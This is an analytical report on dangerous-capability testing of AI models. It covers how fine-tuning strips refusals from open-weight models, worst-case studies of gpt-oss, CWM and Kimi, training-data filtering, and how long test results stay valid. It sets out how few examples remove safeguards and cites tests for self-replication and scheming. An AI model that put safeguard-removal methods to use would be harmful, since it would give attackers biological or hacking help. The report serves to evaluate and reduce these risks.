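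A user can also create a dangerous version by accident. Someone might fine-tune an open-weight model for ordinary work, weaken its refusals without noticing, and publish the result. An attacker who doesn't know how to train a model could then download that copy.

Testing the released system or a helpful-only version cannot show how capable a version users will be able to make. An attacker with the weights can remove the safeguards that lower the released system's score and add the specialized training that the helpful-only version lacks. Even a test of a copy fine-tuned for the task, like the one that scored 70% in the earlier invented example, measures only what one team achieved, and a team with better data might do better.

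### How much fine-tuning weakens refusals

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by researchers at the AI safety organization FAR.AI, measured five of Meta's Llama 3 models before and after removing their safeguards. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while the modified models complied with up to 95%. Fine-tuning took as few as 51 examples, and one server with eight high-end chips could handle every model except the largest, which the researchers had to fine-tune in compressed form.

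As in the tests by Bowen and colleagues, the models' scores on multiple-choice questions barely changed. Fine-tuning did have a drawback for the attacker, because it worsened the models' answers to harmless trivia questions. A grader rated these answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', with less damage in larger models. A different method without training left the quality of the answers almost unchanged.

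As explained earlier, the toolkit multiplies a model's compliance, c, by its accuracy on harmless stand-in questions, a. The researchers call the product its effective dangerous capability:

E = c × a

The safety gap is the difference in E between the stripped model and the original. Suppose a model answers 80% of the stand-in questions correctly. It complies with 4% of dangerous requests at first and 95% after someone removes its safeguards. E rises from 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.03 to 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so the safety gap is 0.73.

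The gap grew with model size in both families tested, Llama 3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). Accuracy on the biology questions also rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If removing the safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both models, the difference in accuracy alone would widen the gap from 0.90 × 0.55 = 0.50 to 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.77.

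With the safeguards on, E stayed roughly constant as the models grew, because the larger ones had more knowledge but also refused more reliably. A developer who tested only the released versions would have concluded that the larger models were no more dangerous than the smaller ones.

The measure has several weaknesses. Each stand-in question has four possible answers, so a model with no knowledge of biology gets 25% by guessing, and its E is 0.25 if it complies with every request. Correcting for guessing would make the effect of size look larger, with the smallest Llama model scoring about 40% and the largest about 80%. Multiplying two averages also assumes that a model is as accurate on the requests it accepts as on the ones it refuses.

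The finding about size comes from only two model families. The five Llama models also come from three different releases (3.1, 3.2 and 3.3), and the 70-billion-parameter one complied much more often than the others even with its safeguards on, so size was not the only difference between them. None of the models had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. The tests also measured only dangerous information already in the models, whereas a determined attacker might train them on more.

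### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Developers of earlier open models had estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that refusal rates describe only the released version.

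The researchers imagined an attacker with expertise in training models, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They started from a near-final checkpoint, which they said had similar capabilities to the released model. Further training reduced refusals to near 0% without lowering scores on general science questions. The researchers then made one version that specialized in biology and another in hacking.

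For biology, they compared the result with a helpful-only version of o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold. They also compared it with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

One set of questions covered the stages of making a biological weapon. The released gpt-oss model scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

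The fine-tuned version was weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. On one test of this skill, every model scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. The fine-tuned version beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the two models scored about the same on average.

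Training for hacking achieved much less. The score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error and o3 still did better. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuned model would need 367 tries per exercise to reach 75% on the professional set. An attacker could make that many tries while searching public source code for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

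The original model never refused the hacking tests. It usually failed them because it managed its time badly, had trouble with its tools, or gave up too soon. These are general weaknesses in agents, and a developer may remove them while improving its model for ordinary work. The result is therefore weak evidence about later open models, even if their developers add no hacking data.

The study supported the release in two ways. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also found that at least one existing open model scored nearly as well as the fine-tuned version on most of the biology tests, so the release would add little to what attackers could already get.

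### Objections to the study

The conclusion about the High threshold is hard for outsiders to check. METR (2025) reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented 8, including 5 of the 6 most urgent. METR had also asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them.

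Readers can therefore tell that the fine-tuned model was no better than o3 overall, but not how far o3 was from the threshold. The distance may have been small. A month earlier, as a precaution, OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

The study also may not have tested the worst possible case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. METR noted that the study left out actors with more resources, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and then publishes the weights.

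Some evidence suggests that restoring the documents would not have helped much. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a model with similar general ability. With refusals removed from both, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini. But the two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing data.

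Another objection is that OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the rival open models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so fine-tuning the rivals too would strengthen OpenAI's claim that the release added little. A more serious problem is that OpenAI's hacking tests compared gpt-oss only with o3 and left out rival open models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later published scores for several open models. On two hacking tests, gpt-oss scored 42.2% and 49.5%, while DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 36.0% and 35.5%. The release may therefore have raised the hacking ability available in open models, although OpenAI judged gpt-oss's ability to be well below High.

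### Applying the result to a new model

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models fine-tuned from the gpt-oss models to label content according to a policy supplied by the user. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports no new worst-case test. It argues that the earlier result still applies because OpenAI added no biology or cybersecurity data during fine-tuning.

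The argument for relying on the original study instead of testing the new models is fairly strong. That study had already examined what further training could add, and it used biology and hacking data that the new models were not trained on. The new models were also no better in general. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger one averaged 80.9% on a multilingual knowledge test, compared with 81.3% for the original model.

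Still, training a model without dangerous data doesn't guarantee that its dangerous abilities stay the same. The hacking version of gpt-oss failed mainly because of general weaknesses, which training on harmless tasks could reduce. The new training clearly improved at least one ability of the larger model, whose accuracy at applying several policies at once rose from 32.5% to 46.3%. OpenAI could have strengthened the argument cheaply by repeating the biology and hacking tests that the original model rarely refused. If the scores had not changed, there would have been little reason to repeat the expensive fine-tuning.

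### Meta's assessment of CWM

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 2026; first published by Song, Ney and colleagues in September 2025) covers Code World Model (CWM), an open model with 32 billion parameters that specializes in code. Meta found that CWM was generally no more capable in the dangerous areas it tested than three other open models, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. It concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add meaningful risk.

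In cybersecurity, CWM solved 10 of 40 professional-level exercises within ten tries each, while the other models solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. In biology, CWM did worse than the best comparison model on every test in the table, but about as well as the human experts:

| Test | CWM | Best comparison model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
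| Virology troubleshooting | 23.8% | 40.7% | 22.0% |
| Work with human pathogens | 31.2% | 48.1% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | 32.7% | 47.4% | 33.0% |

These scores support the claim that better models were already available. They don't support a claim that CWM lacks dangerous knowledge.

Meta did not fine-tune CWM to remove refusals or add dangerous skills. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but it called such fine-tuning a valuable direction and said it intended to explore it. The assumption is the weakest part of the assessment, because one person who knows how to fine-tune the model can publish the modified weights for everyone else to download. Wallace and colleagues noted that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

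Fine-tuning could also change the ranking, because the four models may gain different amounts from it. A model built for code, for example, might gain more from training in hacking than a general model would. Meta observed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on an exercise without carrying out the steps, which may have lowered its score. Comparing fine-tuned versions would have removed that problem and come closer to measuring what an attacker could obtain.

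### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. An attacker can't give the model that knowledge just by training away its refusals, so this protection might survive an open-weight release.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of the models and left it in for another. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. Filtering took less than 1% of the total training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

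O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the missing knowledge back to the filtered models. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. According to the researchers, attackers can consistently undo protections added after pretraining within several hundred steps or fewer.

The result is impressive next to those earlier methods, but 300 million tokens is a small amount of training for a well-funded attacker. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at 6 × parameters × tokens. For these models, that is

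6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed would take about nine hours. The attacker in the gpt-oss study, with at least $1 million to spend, could train thousands of times longer. Collecting enough good text might be harder than paying for the chips, especially if the important details are not public.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A different kind of safeguard helped against this, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. Filtering therefore protects better against requests for obscure facts than against requests to apply facts the user can look up. The models were small and had not been trained as assistants or agents, so the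 result may not hold for a leading open model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with a much larger model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company removed hacking data before releasing the model in October 2026. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released version scored 81%, a version made without removing that data scored 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%.

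The removal reduced the Moonshot model's gain over K3 from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. The change looks larger when measured by failures, because the share of tasks the model failed doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

Extra tries could make up some of the difference. If failures were random, a second try would raise the success rate from 81% to 1 − 0.19², or about 96%. The real gain would be smaller, because the failures are probably concentrated on the hardest tasks.

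Moonshot's data removal differs from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, says the company removed cybersecurity data from its training text and reinforcement learning environments. But according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, the removal could not have erased whatever the base had already learned about hacking.

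Moonshot also wanted to preserve the model's general programming skill, which overlaps heavily with hacking. Finding a flaw in a program requires much of the same understanding as repairing it. An attacker fine-tuning the model for hacking would therefore start with a model that already had most of the skills needed.

How long the gap lasts therefore depends on the attacker's budget, data and skill. The 90.5% score shows that Moonshot's own training could take the model at least that far, so a cautious developer should assume that someone with enough resources could reach it too. To find out how much of that training an attacker would have to repeat, testers could train the released version on hacking tasks and record how its score rises with each additional day of computation. The gap offers much less protection if it can be closed in an afternoon than if closing it takes a specialist team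 several months.

The model's size should slow some attackers down. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts it in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights would take up about 1.5 terabytes. Holding them would require 19 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training would require more. Most individuals don't have access to that much hardware, but many companies and governments do. Once one of them publishes a retrained copy, others can use it without repeating the training.

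### Judging an open model by the danger it adds

OpenAI and Meta both relied partly on the argument that a release is acceptable if it adds little to the danger from existing open models. This argument is strongest when a better model is already public. Withholding CWM would not have stopped anyone from downloading gpt-oss-120b, which scored higher on most of Meta's biology tests, and would have deprived researchers of a useful coding model. Open models also let people study AI systems independently and use them without sending private data to a company. Moonshot argues that they help more organizations check their own software for flaws.

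Comparing models is also easier than judging absolute danger. Testers disagree about what score on a biology exam would correspond to a real weapon, but they can give two models the same exam and see which does better. Wallace and colleagues gave added danger more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little after publishing the weights.

The main objection is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose developers regard a rise of three percentage points over the best open model as negligible. If the best open model scores 40% and the danger threshold is 60%, seven such releases will take open models to 61%, although each rise seemed negligible. Wallace and colleagues warned about this and recommended considering absolute danger as well as the increase over existing models.

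The baseline can also change quickly. When OpenAI began its study, the strongest open model in its comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out before the study ended, and OpenAI concluded that they had caught up with gpt-oss, which had not itself become any safer. By the next month, gpt-oss was part of the baseline for CWM.

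Measurement error makes the problem worse. On some of the tests, the margins of error were several points wide, so a developer could miss a small but real increase. If each developer reports no clear difference from the previous model, the baseline can rise a long way without anyone detecting an increase.

A new model that scores the same as an old one can also give more people the same ability if it costs much less to run or fine-tune. The larger gpt-oss model fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, and the smaller one can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

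A developer might instead compare an open model with closed ones and argue that attackers could get more help from the closed ones. The evidence on hacking is mixed. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the most recent leading models. TechInformed reported that, on 41 tasks involving the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average.

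But the testers had turned off the system-level safeguards that the public versions of the closed US models have, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The difference in raw ability may therefore exaggerate the difference in what an ordinary attacker can obtain. The closed models' advantage also tends to be temporary. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Once an open model reaches the same level, its developer can't withdraw it.

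Judging a release by the danger it adds is therefore reasonable only if there is also a fixed upper limit. The developer should fine-tune its own model and the strongest rivals with similar effort, compare them on cost as well as ability, and include an older model so that gradual increases remain visible. For example, K3.1 Pro's 81% looks restrained next to the 90.5% that Moonshot could have released, but it is far above the 33% of K3, whose weights were already public.

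## Training that continues after the test

A developer usually keeps changing a model after testing it. It may train the model for several more weeks before release and update it for months afterwards. Better tools can also improve what the model can do without further training. A test result is therefore valid only for a limited time, which the developer can estimate from the score, the threshold and the pace of improvement.

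### How a result goes out of date

When training continues between a test and release, the reason is usually scheduling. Developers often start expert tests on an unfinished checkpoint and continue post-training while the tests run. In the earlier invented example, a snapshot taken partway through post-training scored 48% on the laboratory test, below the 60% threshold, but the helpful-only model later scored 63%. The snapshot's reassuring result would have been out of date before release.

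After release, the developer may train the model further to fix faults or add skills, often without changing the product's name. Customers may then be using a different checkpoint from the one in the published safety report.

A model's performance can also improve without changes to its weights, for example when a better scaffold lets it finish tasks it used to abandon. Davidson and colleagues warned that such improvements are hard to govern because many people besides the developer can make them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, adds that reasoning models make such improvements easier, since they often do better when given more computation per answer.

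Low scores go out of date faster than high ones, because later training is more likely to add an ability than to remove one. Refusal results can become wrong in either direction, because later training may make a model more likely or less likely to refuse.

### A simple expiry rule

Suppose a model scores s on a test with a danger threshold of T. The tester allows e points for error, so the highest plausible score today is s + e. If scores grow by g points a month, the highest plausible score after t months is s + e + gt. The result holds until that reaches T, which happens when

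t = (T − s − e) / g

With T = 60, s = 45, e = 5 and g = 2, the test result stays valid for (60 − 45 − 5) / 2 = 5 months. If growth doubles to 4 points a month, it stays valid for 2.5 months. If s + e is above T, the test did not show that the model was below the threshold.

The five months start from the date of the checkpoint, not the release. If the developer releases the model two months after the test, only three months remain. The developer also needs time to retest the model and build safeguards. If retesting takes one month and building safeguards takes two, retesting has to start two months after the first test. At the doubled growth rate, the result holds for less than the three months this preparation takes, so the developer should start on the safeguards without waiting for another test.

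The rule makes three assumptions, any of which can be wrong. It assumes that growth is steady, that the developer knows the rate, and that e covers everything that could make the score too low, including weak elicitation and sampling error.

Training often raises scores in jumps. In the invented example, the second part of post-training added 15 points. If a model with a score of 45 and an error allowance of 5 goes through a similar stage, its highest plausible score rises to 65, and the test result expires when the stage ends. A developer who knows a big training stage is coming should subtract the expected jump from the margin before dividing by g.

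The monthly gain in percentage points also depends on the model's score. Suppose a model scores 10% and gains about 0.7 points a month. With the same threshold and error allowance, the result stays valid for about five years under the rule. But if the log-odds rise steadily, as in the earlier forecasts, the gain reaches 2 points a month as the score nears 50%, and the result stays valid for little more than two years.

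The rule fails when a test becomes too easy, as one of OpenAI's did for Astra, because the measured growth rate falls to zero even if the ability is still rising. In less extreme cases, the growth rate is uncertain. If g could be anywhere from 1 to 4, the result in the example could last anywhere from ten months (g = 1) to two and a half months (g = 4). A developer trying to rule out danger should use the shorter period.

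### How fast models are improving

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

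The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Applied to the example, in which the earlier pace was 2 points a month and the margin is 10 points, these figures give:

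| Growth estimate | Multiple of earlier pace | Life of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 1 | 5.0 months |
| METR's low figure | 1.3 | 3.8 months |
| Index, all developers | 1.4 | 3.6 months |
| Index, Anthropic only | 1.9 | 2.6 months |
| METR's high figure | 3 | 1.7 months |

The table is only an illustration, because scores on an index of general ability don't rise at the same rate as scores on a test of weapons knowledge. The estimate also describes progress from one model to the next, so it doesn't show how quickly an existing model improves through updates or better tools. Epoch AI found that progress sped up from 2024 on several measures, but cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Those tasks include much laboratory work, whereas many hacking tasks have a clear test of success. A developer should therefore measure progress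 separately for each dangerous capability.

Outsiders can also underestimate the pace if they see only released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once it included newer internal models. But readers cannot check the whole case. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) added that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

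The pace may not stay constant either. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that this could compound, because better models help researchers build still better ones. But faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI would have to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. If the pace did compound, starting at 2 points a month and doubling every six months, the example's five months would shrink to slightly under four.

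According to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measurement is also getting harder. Testers therefore have to allow more for error, which further shortens how long a result stays valid. If the allowance in the example rises from 5 points to 8 while growth doubles, the result lasts less than two months.

Outside reviews take time too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, almost four months after July 15. Even if METR was right about the July models, the models Anthropic had in November needed a separate assessment.

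### Versions tested and versions released

In 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, early access to several versions of GPT-4. The center tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this in preliminary experiments. But the testers never had the final version and could not fine-tune the ones they had. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version had improvements relevant to some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier ones.

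The result clearly did not carry over to the final version, because OpenAI reduced some of the weaknesses that had limited the model in the test. OpenAI said that a reliable judgment would require tests of the final version and fine-tuning by the center. Readers could not estimate the effect of the changes because the *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the training method and the amount of computation.

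A similar problem arose in December 2024 with OpenAI's o1, which appeared to do worse on some of the company's dangerous-capability tests than the preview version customers already had. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon explained that the company had run those tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions than the released model. Asked why OpenAI had not repeated them, Roon said that rapid progress meant writing more safety reports, and that the tests were meant to "certify that models are not dangerous" rather than show off what they could do.

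Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that a safety report released with o1 should describe o1, and that readers had no clear results for o1 pro, a more powerful version. The criticism seems right given the purpose of the tests. A company can safely use a weaker checkpoint to show off its model, since the released model will only look better, but to certify that the model is not dangerous, it needs a score that is, if anything, too high.

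Better instruction-following could also raise scores on nearly every test, because a model that doesn't follow the instructions or formats its answer wrongly can fail a task it could otherwise do. Mowshowitz pointed to METR's outside tests of o1, where METR estimated that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Reusing the old results might still have been reasonable if the scores were far enough below the thresholds. OpenAI could have shown this by repeating the automated tests on the released model and reporting the difference.

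The company xAI was more open about its choice of version. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) discloses that every evaluation used a "near-final release checkpoint", with safeguards removed for the tests of dangerous capabilities. It does not describe what changed between that checkpoint and the release. xAI also left its assessments of autonomous hacking, radiological and nuclear risks unchanged from those of an earlier model, Grok 4. It separately reported that Grok 4 Fast's dangerous capabilities were close to but below Grok 4's.

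A stronger model's result can serve as an upper limit for a weaker one, but only if the stronger model is also better at the dangerous capability being tested. xAI's later figures for Grok 4 put it well ahead of Grok 4 Fast on a set of hacking exercises (43% against 30%). The two were almost level on a virology test (55% against 54.5%), and Grok 4 Fast was slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions about hacking (81.4% against 79%). Grok 4's results are therefore more convincing as a limit on Grok 4 Fast's ability to carry out attacks than on its knowledge of hacking.

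xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that xAI ran its own tests on the deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated. Outside testers used an early snapshot to test the model's refusals and look for deception and scheming. These results are the most likely to change during late training, so the outside testers had the less suitable version. xAI also offers a mode in which several Grok 4.20 agents work together, but it reported dangerous-capability scores only for the single-agent mode. Even a test of the final weights can miss abilities that depend on how the product uses those weights.

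SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with OpenAI's biology filter turned off. It ran its question-based tests only on the newer checkpoint, which scored 52% on virology troubleshooting. That was higher than the score of any model SecureBio had tested before or any of the human experts. Three biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with the two checkpoints. The report identifies which checkpoint produced each set of scores, so readers can tell how recent the evidence is.

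The high scores SecureBio measured should remain informative after release, because the final model would have to lose knowledge to score well below them. SecureBio's findings on refusals are less likely to hold. On most of a set of protein-design tasks, the newer checkpoint refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability, and it sometimes gave a partial solution after refusing. OpenAI could have changed both behaviors with a little more training.

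### The retesting rules in Anthropic's 2025 policy

A company that writes its retesting rules in advance has less room to decide, close to a release, that an old result will do. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025 and which Anthropic has since replaced, required a full assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last one to receive such an assessment. Either of two changes was enough:

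- On automated tests in risky subjects, the model had improved as much as it would from at least four times the effective computation. This measure combines training computation with improvements in method.
- Six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar time because it had no good way to measure these gains.

The official responsible for the policy could also order an assessment at any time. Below these triggers, the policy required no further testing.

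Anthropic was right to compare each model with the last one fully assessed. Suppose a developer makes three updates, each equivalent to doubling the computation. If it compared each update only with the one before, none would reach the fourfold trigger, although together they amount to an eightfold increase. Under Anthropic's rule, the second update would trigger an assessment.

A weakness of the fourfold trigger was that it did not depend on how close the model was to a threshold. In the earlier forecasting example, each doubling of computation raised the log-odds by 0.388. A model that started at 45% would reach 64% after two doublings, so it would pass the 60% threshold before the trigger required a new assessment. Anthropic partly allowed for this. If a model was just below a threshold, the responsible official could set a stricter limit on further training until stronger safeguards were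 ready. A limit of one doubling would have stopped the example model at about 55%.

A different problem with the six-month trigger was that the amount of progress in six months can change. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six months as it used to make in a year. Faster progress reaches the fourfold trigger sooner, but developers have to shorten a calendar trigger as progress speeds up. One safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lets the developer test more often, or lower the score that triggers a warning, if progress outruns its "safety buffer".

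Anthropic also required a margin for later gains in capability. To pass, a model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques, even if a customer fine-tuned it or someone stole it in the following months. Testers therefore had to forecast how much scores would rise before the next full assessment. The expiry rule rests on the same reasoning. Anthropic called the forecasts informal and acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

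### When a small update can go without a new test

Repeating every expert test after every update would be impractical and could delay updates that make a model safer, such as a fix for a newly found jailbreak. But a developer that skips the tests needs evidence that the old result still applies, not just a claim that the update is small.

The amount of training is a poor guide to its effect, and the source of the training data is a better one. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, for example, a teacher's solutions to a few problems had a larger effect than ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer should be especially cautious about an update that uses a stronger model's answers, adds material on a dangerous subject or trains the model to work longer with tools.

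Improvements that look harmless can also make a model easier to misuse. xAI found that Grok 4.20 was better at following system prompts, which made it more vulnerable to prompts that encouraged misuse. In tests with such prompts, it complied with harmful requests 32% of the time, compared with 20% for Grok 4.1. Grok 4.20 was a full new model rather than a small update, but any training that improves instruction-following could have a similar effect.

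The developer should therefore run the automated tests on the old and new versions with the same tools and the same number of tries. The tests also need enough questions to detect a change that matters. Suppose each version answers a separate set of 200 questions and both score 45%. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so at 95% confidence the results rule out a gain of more than about 8 points, but not a smaller one. That is barely precise enough for a margin of 10 points. Ruling out a gain of more than 3 points would take about 1,500 questions for each version, or usually fewer if both answer the same ones.

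Developers should compare the updated model with the last version that had a full test, as in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The comparison should include at least a few long tasks with tools, because an update can make a model more persistent without changing its score on short questions. The old result must also be within its expiry date, because outsiders may have found better prompts and tools since the test, even if the update changed nothing.

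Developers can decide which later models a test result will cover before they know what the next model will look like. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of sabotage risk for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Setting the scope in advance makes it harder to apply an old result to a new model just because the company is eager to release it. But the scope has to be defined by things the company can measure, such as scores on named tests. Otherwise, the company could still decide later that almost any model falls within it.

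If the evidence is inconclusive and there is no time for a full test, the developer can add safeguards as though the model had crossed the threshold. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to doing this for models that it could not show were far enough below a threshold. This may inconvenience customers unnecessarily, but it lets the developer release an update without relying on an outdated score. It would not work for an open-weight model.

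## How company safety frameworks define the model to be tested

A safety framework is a document in which a company commits in advance to how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. It can limit the company's freedom to wait until release is near and then test whichever version suits its schedule. When METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, nine covered when or how often to test, and seven covered how to bring out a model's full capabilities. The frameworks from Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI covered neither. Even the detailed frameworks from OpenAI and Anthropic leave much about the tested version to the company's judgment.

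### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* gives the clearest description of the version to test. It distinguishes the "deployment candidate model", which OpenAI wants to assess, from the version its testers use. The tests should approximate everything an attacker could get out of the candidate. Testers therefore use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds and a version that almost never refuses the test questions, even if that requires a separate model. They should also adjust their effort to the access that attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

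This amounts to a helpful-only test, which suits the purpose of ruling out danger. But the framework has no rule for checking that the low-refusal version is as capable as the candidate. It partly makes up for this by treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do, though it doesn't specify how much more to allow for.

The section on testing scope covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risk. It gives four examples:

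- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- any agent that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", including significant agents used only inside the company
- a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- a small update or a distilled model whose capabilities rise unexpectedly far

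The third example covers a risk that a rule about new models would miss. A model that is safe to offer through a website can become dangerous once customers can train it, even though the developer has not changed its weights.

The fourth is harder to apply, because OpenAI can't know whether an update has unexpectedly raised capabilities without testing it. According to a footnote, models fine-tuned, distilled or compressed from one below the High threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly. OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss-safeguard fits this rule, since the company relied on its earlier study of gpt-oss. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

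The exception for risks that existing safeguards address could also reduce testing as models improve. Once OpenAI has safeguards for High biological capability, an update that stays within High may need no new assessment. That saves work, but High covers a wide range of ability, so the same safeguards can become inadequate as the model improves.

### Rules for models still in development

Most of the *Preparedness Framework* is about deployments, but its rules for Critical capability apply earlier. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI "will select an appropriate checkpoint during development" to assess. The framework leaves the choice of checkpoint to the company. The assessment also depends on a forecast, and forecasts of test scores have a mixed record. A company that underestimates what the next training stage will add might not select a checkpoint.

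For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified them, but it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

As far as the public record shows, Astra reached the Critical level before OpenAI revised its framework. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI described the revision as still to come, and two weeks later it designated Astra as Critical. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety documentation during training.

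OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule, because it had introduced new controls and kept work paused until it met them. But the framework did not describe a Critical standard, so it gives outsiders nothing to compare those controls with. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, has separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. That division fits the events of 2026 better than rules that focus mainly on deployment.

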